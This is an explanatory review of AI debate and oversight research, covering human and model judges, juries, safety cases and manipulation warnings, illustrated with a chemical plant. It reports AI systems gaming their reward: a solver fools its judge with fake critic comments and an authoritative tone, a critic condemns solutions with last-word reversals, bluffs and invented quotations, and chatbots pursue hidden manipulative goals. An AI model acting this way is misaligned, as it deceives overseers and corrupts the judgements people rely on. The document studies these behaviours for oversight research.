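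Dai also suspected the repair might defeat almost every argument. Suppose the manager could face 100,000 equally likely questions about the plant. With ε at 1%, the opponent could overrule 1,000 of them. If the case for a plan depended on only 200, the opponent could overrule all 200 and block the plan, even if it was safe. If ε applied only to those 200 questions, the opponent could overrule just two.

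### Several judges instead of one

Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge each debate. If three jurors vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 60% this gives 65%, and a jury of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Adding jurors therefore improves the verdict only if each juror is right more than half the time.

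If all the jurors share a bias and make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help. Three jurors who are right about the same 60% of questions will be right 60% of the time when they vote. *Jury theorems*, a review of the mathematics of group voting, concludes that the classic claim that huge groups are infallible is wrong in almost all real applications.

Average accuracy can also hide questions on which a jury does worse than a single juror. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions but, because of a shared bias, only 20% of the time on the rest. Each juror's overall accuracy is 60%, and a jury of three raises it to 65%, as before. But on the questions affected by the bias, the jury lowers accuracy from 20% to 10%. An AI that could steer debates towards those questions would mislead the jury more often than it would mislead a single juror.

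A plant would therefore gain more from jurors with different blind spots, such as an operator, a control engineer and a maintenance technician, than from three managers with the same training. But people with different jobs may still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

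### What a safety case would require of judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI that does AI research inside a company. The AI works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the company resets the data centre. The company would have to show that the AI has learned to debate well, that debating well makes its answers mostly correct, that continued training keeps them correct during use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

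Good debating produces correct answers only if the human judges' systematic errors stay within a known limit. Judges can make random errors, because these should average out during training. In practice, a model would imitate the judges to save their time, so its systematic errors would need a limit too.

The company could test people's judgement by comparing their verdicts in trial debates with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but people might judge other subjects less well. Where there are no known answers, it could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. It would also have to decide how much error is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, where they expect people to be more biased, but they still consider good human judgement one of the hardest requirements to meet.

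The AI might also hold back arguments during training. If the opponent deliberately never mentioned shared pipes, the judge would never reward it for mentioning them, so training wouldn't correct the omission. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case.

The company would hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each of three debates, it would pass all three one time in 1,000. But if the paper relied on something the judges predictably get wrong, it could pass every time.

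The sketch applies only where a few mistakes can't do much harm. That might be true of the plant's maintenance schedule, where further training could correct an AI that had won a few debates dishonestly, but not of its emergency shutdown system. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating an AI's possible actions before it takes any of them, but expect this to solve only part of the problem.

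## Experiments with people judging AI debates

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch works only if people can judge debates without making too many predictable mistakes. Researchers can test this by choosing questions with known answers and counting how often people pick the right answer after reading a debate. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

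Early experiments found that debate didn't help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one case for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole text did no better with these cases than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either. Debate did better once the debaters could argue at more length about a text that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and when the debaters were more skilled, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate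 in consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported similar gains with language models as debaters, and their human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Besides having a document that the overseer lacks, a more capable AI may also know more, reason better and argue better. Carro and colleagues came closer to that situation in October 2026, when they had members of the public judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They collected 507 judgements on subjects such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

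One question was about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that it funded research into them, then lost interest because they weren't viable. One AI pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

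Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of argument and then chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. In the consultancy condition, participants could question the single advocate. The table shows the paper's percentages as numbers of people.

| | Debate | Single advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
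| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The single advocate changed more minds than the debate did, but it led people away from the right answer about as often as toward it. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 11% of those who had been right switched away from it. With a single advocate, the figures were 41% and 44%, respectively. People who heard the single advocate also gained the most confidence, despite becoming no more accurate.

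The debate group started below 50%, so it may have improved partly because its first guesses were unlucky. Luck can't explain all of the improvement, because people who were just guessing again would have abandoned right and wrong answers at similar rates. But the two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance with so few people.

Debate helped people who started with a mistaken view of the whole subject, but it still left them less accurate than a coin toss. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. They believed, for example, that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Accuracy among people with the correct general view rose from 62% to 70%. A chemical plant's safety manager who already thinks that pressure alarms are meaningless may therefore need more than one good debate to correct that view.

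Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included people from other parts of the study, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. A plant could act only on confident verdicts and order more tests for the rest, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts might still be wrong.

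An accuracy of 57.6% would rarely justify relying on the verdict. Suppose four in five of the AI's plans are safe, and the manager judges safe and unsafe plans equally well. Following the debate then beats both approving everything and rejecting everything only if an unsafe plan does between about 3 and 5.4 times as much harm as a safe plan does good. Below that range the manager should approve every plan, and above it they should reject every plan. With the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported, the range would be about 0.5 to 29. That would cover most maintenance decisions, but not those about an emergency shutdown system where an unsafe plan does 100 times as much harm as a safe plan does good.

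### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups. Giving more weight to confident voters raised this to 65.3%, the best result in any of the human experiments, although with so few groups the margin of error is about 11 points.

The researchers formed these groups afterwards, so the voters had never spoken to one another. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. The formula for three independent jurors predicts that, at that accuracy, the majority would be right 63% of the time, which is very close to the result.

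Discussing a debate didn't make people judge it more accurately. When groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. About as many people changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In panels of three identical AI judges, by contrast, outnumbered members switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). A plant that wants several engineers to judge a debate should probably have them write down their verdicts separately and count those.

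### When people already have strong views

Most participants probably cared little about supersonic aviation policy. In 2025, other researchers tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. On the COVID-19 claims, its advantage was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 among sceptics.

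Sceptics and people with mainstream views were about equally accurate after a debate, so the gap doesn't mean debate worked badly for sceptics. It arose mainly because people with mainstream views seemed to do worse with a single advocate. The debaters drew more on conflicting evidence than the single advocates did, and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories. Having an opponent may therefore change what an AI writes, as well as giving the judge a second opinion.

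### Rhetoric in detective-story debates

Both sides of a debate get the same chance to speak, but one may be better at rhetoric. Liu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using four detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had suspected. Both AIs had to stick to facts from the story. Each of 369 people read one debate without seeing the story, and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

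There were 68 debates in all. In 64 of them, one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which relies on the pull of whatever the judge heard first
- greater length, including an extra supporting reason
- logical fallacies, such as presenting a false choice between two options
- professional-sounding jargon

The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of these debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. On average, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would therefore win about 59%.

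The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, since relatively few people saw each one, and the study doesn't show which technique is the most dangerous. The result for length also partly reflects content, because an extra reason might legitimately change someone's mind.

Two features of the design probably made the techniques look more powerful than they would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept a debate only if its technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges and backfired with none. They also rewrote only the side that used the technique, so the opponent had no chance to point out that a long speech was padding or that a choice was false. The experiment therefore did not test Irving and colleagues' hope that debaters would expose each other's manipulation.

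Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The difference could partly reflect which stories were easier, rather than an advantage to speaking first, because the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier experiment with an AI judge, but there taking turns favoured the second speaker. A plant can't correct for the effect without knowing which speaker benefits, but it can have both AIs write at the same time and show their statements to different judges in different orders.

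### Spotting the biased side

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Of those who had read a debate with one of the four techniques, 30% correctly named the side that used it, and 11% named the technique. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount the argument. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have rejected it. Most people did not identify the biased side even when asked directly. Overseers who rely on noticing manipulation would miss most of it, at least if they are no better at this than the participants.

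Paying attention to particular kinds of evidence may be more useful. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and physical evidence may have pointed to the culprit in the easier stories. But a plant could easily require each AI to name the drawing, log entry or inspection that supports its main claim, and have the manager look at those before reading anything else.

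### Checking an AI that is usually right

Consultancy is an easy method to beat, because trusting an advocate that is wrong half the time is no better than tossing a coin. An AI that a company uses will be right much more often, so a method of oversight has to improve on accepting the AI's answers.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested how hard this is. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the answers were usually, but not always, right. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

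GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. When they found nothing that contradicted an answer, many took that as a sign that it was correct. The same could happen to a manager who reads the AI's ten pages, searches the plant's records for problems, and finds none because the AI never suggested looking at the pipes. In the experiment, GPT-4's poor suggestions may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. On the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

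Recchia and colleagues had earlier tested very short debates with 192 people and an older model. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and people who also read a brief case for each answer were right 73%. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a study in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy makes sense for scoring well, but it provides no check on the model where the person knows least. They knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten consulting a leading model that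 argues for its own answer.

But average accuracy can be a misleading target for an overseer. If four in five plans are safe and the AI argues for all of them, an overseer who always agrees will be right 80% of the time but will approve every unsafe plan.

Methods that combine people's judgements with an AI's have a similar problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two such methods across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, a person answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In the other, the person and the AI answered independently, and a second person decided if they disagreed. The independent method was more accurate overall, because people shown the AI's advice tended to keep their own answer when the advice was correct, whereas the second person often chose the AI's answer when it was right.

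That seems to favour keeping the AI's advice away from the people who decide. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it more reliably than the tie-breakers did, partly because people judging independently tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The independent method did better overall because such cases were uncommon, but they matter most for a decision about the shutdown system. The plant's AI would also vote for its own plan every time, so the independent vote would have to come from another model.

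### How debate can help and still reward rhetoric

Carro and colleagues measured whether people get closer to the truth by reading a debate, while Liu and colleagues measured whether a debater gains by using rhetoric. Both can happen in the same debate, so the two results are compatible.

In the science debates, the true side won 57.6% of the time, 7.6 points above chance. In the detective debates, a rhetorical technique raised a side's win rate by 8.6 points. If both effects applied in the same debate and only the dishonest side used the technique, judges would be right about 49% of the time. If both sides used it equally well, its effects would roughly cancel out and most of the benefit of debate would remain.

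So an overseer should worry less about rhetoric in general than about one side being better at it. Having the same model argue both sides makes such an imbalance less likely. But a debater defending a false answer might rely more on rhetoric, because it has less evidence to offer.

Training could make the problem worse. On these figures, switching from the wrong answer to the right one would raise a debater's win rate by about 15 percentage points, but keeping the wrong answer and learning such a technique would still raise it by almost 9. In the detective debates, rhetoric seems to have mattered more than truth, since the true side won only about 52% of the time. Those stories were deliberately misleading, so the comparison is probably too pessimistic for ordinary technical questions, though it may not be too pessimistic for the hardest decisions, where the evidence also points both ways.

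### Trained debaters, expert judges and high stakes

Neither experiment used debaters trained to persuade human judges. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, and Liu and colleagues told theirs which techniques to use. A trained debater could find techniques no researcher had listed and steer towards questions people predictably get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the claims an adversary would pick.

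Researchers have trained debaters against AI judges. In one part of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the second debater learned to rely mostly on bold bluffs, though giving the first debater an extra turn to respond still made a weakened judge more accurate. Nobody knows whether people would recognize such bluffs. In the 2023 experiments with human debaters, more skilled debaters made judges more accurate, which gives some grounds for optimism, but those debaters argued about a text that settled the question.

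The judges in the 2026 debate experiments were also members of the public. A control engineer would know what a shared pipe means without an AI explaining it, and might recognise empty jargon. But the experienced judges in Wistrich and colleagues' study were still swayed by settlement offers that they knew they should ignore, so expertise in making decisions doesn't rule out the problem.

Judges in the detective study earned at most 50 cents for a correct verdict. People responsible for a reactor would have more at stake, so they would read more carefully and could ask for more time. They might also become more cautious and reject good plans whenever the opposing AI raised a frightening possibility, which would make debate safer but less useful.

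A developer could test this by giving engineers the plant's drawings and having them judge debates about old plans whose outcomes are known. The AI debaters would need to practise against the same engineers for weeks and choose their own arguments. If the engineers' verdicts became more accurate as the debaters improved, reading debates would be a better option with more capable AIs. If the verdicts became less accurate, the plant would need to stop using the debates before the debaters got any better.

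## Letting a weaker AI judge in the human's place

If a more capable AI might talk the chemical plant's safety manager into approving an unsafe plan, the plant could have another model weigh the arguments and show the manager only its verdict. The judge would probably be an older, weaker model, because the company has had longer to test it and so has more reason to trust it.

The AI's text can't frighten, flatter or tire a manager who sees only the weaker model's verdict, "approve" or "reject". A model can also read a hundred cases a week and start each one afresh. But the plan still goes ahead if the judge approves it, so the AI now has to mislead the judge instead, and the plant gains only if the judge is harder to mislead than the manager. A judge that never changes is at a clear disadvantage here, because an AI trained on its verdicts gets thousands of chances to practise misleading it.

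### Training against a judge that never changes

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of such practice. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts replace people's ratings. Each round of training went as follows.

1. The solver, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, read a competition mathematics problem, reasoned in private and wrote out a solution.
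2. In the debate version, a critic read the solution and wrote a short attack on it. The same model played both roles.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the problem and what the players had written, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
4. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic got the rest. Six votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25.
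5. Training made the model more likely to write whatever had earned more, while the judge stayed as it was.

The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for being right, which gave a rough upper limit on its performance.

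A rising reward doesn't prove that the solver is fooling the judge, because a good judge should accept more solutions as the solver improves. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked how closely the verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepted, TN the wrong answers it rejected, FP the wrong answers it accepted and FN the right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

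For example, if a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.73. If the solver then becomes more convincing but no better at mathematics, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The solver's reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.94, while the coefficient would fall to 0.34. The researchers counted a falling coefficient during training as judge hacking.

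### How the solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver took shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained these fake comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

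Tricks like these probably spread because they work on almost any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, a solver rewarded for correct answers did much better on familiar problems than on new ones. For a solver rewarded by the judge, the gap was much smaller. At the plant, a sentence that gets a maintenance schedule past the judge might therefore also get a new shutdown rule past it.

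Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge a pair of solutions and asking which was better sped up hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy and eventually made hacking worse.

### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers. Debate with the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures, but that is only about two percentage points, and the 77.3% figure comes from a single run.

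Accuracy stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. Its default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early on but rarely did later, because it was rewarded for rejections. So if training rewards a rival AI for winning, a plant can't keep that AI fair just by asking it to be.

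The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, but the rewards trained it to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. This was a mild test, since a harmful goal acquired in training might be much harder to override than a line in a prompt.

A critic that knows the right answer may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to get better at convincing the judge.

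### The limit on the critic's words

These results depend on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and cut the critic's reward if it went over. All three limits kept the critic from winning almost every time, though at 150 words it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

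A word limit makes some errors harder to explain clearly than others. A critic could say in 150 words that two sensors share pipe 14 and name the drawing that shows it, but explaining how four harmless settings combine to disable an alarm might take a page. A limit that works for one judge may not work for another, since an AI held to human length still moved people's opinions by almost 10 points.

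When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the critic's bluffs included invented quotations and false claims in capital letters. Letting the solver reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, which had gained nothing from a reply. So a judge may have more need to hear from both sides when it can work out less for itself.

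### When the critic exploits the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, with Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then called it incorrect in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

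Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising. Training compared each solution with others to the same problem, so a better solution was still rewarded if the judge was slightly less likely to reject it. That may be enough for training, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to approve a plan. If the critic pressured the judge into accepting only 5% of safe plans and 1% of unsafe ones, the solver could still learn from the difference, but the plant would lose 19 of every 20 safe plans.

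The word limit and the more capable judge are likelier explanations than the critic's incentives. The critic in the Qwen experiment could write up to 768 tokens, or perhaps 550 words, in each message. Wells and colleagues blame its incentives because it gained only from rejections and had the last word, but both were also true of the main debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, where the judge held up. The experiments also differed in many other ways, and Wells and colleagues report only one run of each version.

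It may be safer not to train the critic, because a fixed critic can't learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) had models write many drafts and kept the most successful. Improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both, and extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to hack. However, Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that a fixed critic was no better than none, so the question remains open.

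### Judges that check and judges that defer

A judge can also be too weak to benefit from a critic's help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training any of them. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It made no reliable difference in the other two.

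Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked answers far less often after a critic had responded, and summarised its disagreement as they would a witness's statement. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a plant could test both conditions on old plans before relying on a judge.

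In the pairs that improved, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. An overseer needs this kind of improvement. If a judge accepts 90% of safe plans and 30% of unsafe ones, and a critic cuts the 30% to 20%, the average result per plan in the worked model rises from 0.12 to 0.32 when accepting an unsafe plan loses 10. When it loses 100, following the judge still loses an average of 3.28 per plan, so the plant should reject everything.

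In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges became more accurate after debates, but the results were mixed when models judged debates on the same scientific topics. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. Both models were still far more accurate than the people, who reached only 58%, but the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken view. A model may therefore be a better judge than a person on subjects where it already does well, even if debate doesn't make it more accurate.

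### Verdicts that change under pressure

The judges in these experiments never had to defend their verdicts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when challenged. Nine leading models judged whether texts were unsafe, toxic or written by AI, and how openly other models had answered political questions. When the researchers asked again without adding information, the models changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts. They changed 25% to 71% in response to scripted objections, repeated for up to ten turns, and 62% to 91% when another model wrote the objections and adapted them to the judge's replies.

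The most effective opening was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge, which immediately changed about 27% of verdicts. How consistently a model answered a repeated question was a poor guide to how well it held its verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

Between 56% and 63% of the changes caused by scripted objections moved away from the right answer, as did 70% of those caused by the adaptive persuader. This suggests that these judges were poor at telling sound objections from unsound ones. It doesn't show that bad arguments persuade models more than good ones, because a judge that starts out right 60% of the time and changes its answer at random will also move away from the right answer in 60% of those changes.

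The researchers chose borderline cases, which raised some of the figures. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts that scripted objections changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as successful as on the borderline cases. The researchers didn't run the same test on people, so a human judge might be no harder to sway.

A plant can avoid much of this by having the judge read the case once and accept no replies. The AI could still put a false claim about three reviewers into its ten pages, so the judge would need a way to confirm that the reviewers exist. Choosing a judge from another company may also help. All three persuader models had more success against other models from their own company than against models from other companies. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed 62% of the verdicts by another Anthropic model and 47% of those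 by other companies' models. But few models were tested, and some are easier for any model to persuade.

The nine models were most likely to change their verdicts under pressure on cases where they had disagreed beforehand, so disagreement between judges is a useful warning. A plant could have several models judge each plan and send the disputed ones to an engineer. But models often make the same mistakes, so unanimous approval wouldn't prove that a plan was safe.

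### Judging questions that have no answer key

Mathematics and programming suit these experiments because researchers can check the answers. Overseers often have to decide questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether to rely on a safety measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a question of this kind by having them pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

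Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only verdicts the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, agreeing 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically close to guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at practical tasks.

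With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody knows which would have worked. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

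Still, the results give little reason to let a model make such decisions alone. If four in five plans are safe, a judge that correctly classifies 60% of safe plans and 60% of unsafe ones is worth following only when an unsafe plan does between 2.7 and 6 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Approving everything is better below that range, and rejecting everything is better above it. At 77% accuracy, the range would be 1.2 to 13. Also, nobody trained the model that wrote the proposals to win a judge's approval, and the mathematics experiments suggest that such training could make a judge's verdicts much less reliable.

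### The human reading that remains

A model judge also needs a standard to follow. Wells and colleagues assume that developers will train the judge to match people's verdicts on a small set of debates. They suspect that companies will prefer their most capable models as judges, since newer models seem at least as well aligned as older ones. But they think developers can be confident in such a judge only on tasks where people can assess the small claims that debates end on.

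People would therefore still have to read some of the AI's arguments, and the judge could learn these readers' predictable mistakes, which could affect every later decision. But the readers could work under better conditions than a manager who has one afternoon to read ten pages. Several engineers could spend weeks on debates about old plans whose outcomes are known, and no reactor would depend on whether one of them was persuaded.

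## Reading the full text with warnings or labels

Anyone who reads an AI's arguments, whether to train a model judge or to decide on a plan, can at least be told what to watch for. The chemical plant could print a warning on the first page of the AI's case, or label particular passages as manipulative. Both methods leave the full text intact, so if page seven describes the pipe that two sensors share, the safety manager will still see it, but will also see everything the AI wrote to persuade them.

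### Flags during a conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tested an interface called DISARM that marks manipulative replies as they arrive. The researchers asked 488 Americans to rate eight statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Three were that AI can help with decisions, communication or emotional problems. The other five were that overworking can lead to better outcomes, that achievement requires optimization, that companies generally act in users' best interests, that paid services can be effective for meeting people, and that people from different backgrounds have incompatible values. Participants then picked one of the statements they had rated lowest and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with a chatbot.

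The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, 238 of them through DISARM. After the third reply, these 238 people saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Each manipulative reply then carried a tag labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If they clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the suspect phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might work on them and what goal it might serve.

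Beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with flags, compared with 15.3 points without them, a 78% reduction. People who saw flags were also less inclined to act on the advice, rating their intention at 3.2 out of 7 compared with 4.2. They disputed the chatbot's claims in about 28% of their messages but challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance.

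These flags were better than an overseer could normally expect. Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one of 17 tactics and one of five hidden incentives, and the interface took its flags from that plan. The researchers had first tried having a language model infer the tactics from the text. Its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49). A plant without access to its AI's plans would have to rely on something like that language model.

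Warnings based only on the text can still help when the tricks are fairly crude. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery and favouring particular brands. People followed 53.7% of the chatbot's slanted recommendations when a separate model warned them during the conversation, compared with 71.7% without warnings. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning made a clear difference. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 30 people.

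### A short warning before reading

A warning of a few sentences takes far fewer resources than a live monitor. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. A more specific version added that this AI had instructions to make the reader agree, or disagree, with a particular claim.

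In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that usually argued against their view. Warnings reduced the change in their views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A specific warning worked no better than a general one. A manager reading a proposal already knows which way the AI is arguing, so a reminder would probably add little.

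Telling people they are dealing with an AI does even less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted their views by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group knew it was an AI anyway. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

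The plant could also label the AI's written argument with the instructions the AI was given, but this might falsely reassure the manager. The instructions could call for accuracy even though training on past approvals had taught the AI to write whatever gets approved.

Some accurate warnings hardly change what people do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a chatbot promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the books in a catalogue, and 61.2% of people picked a promoted one. With an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% still did, a difference that could be due to chance. But the promoted books were no worse on average, so people had little reason to avoid them.

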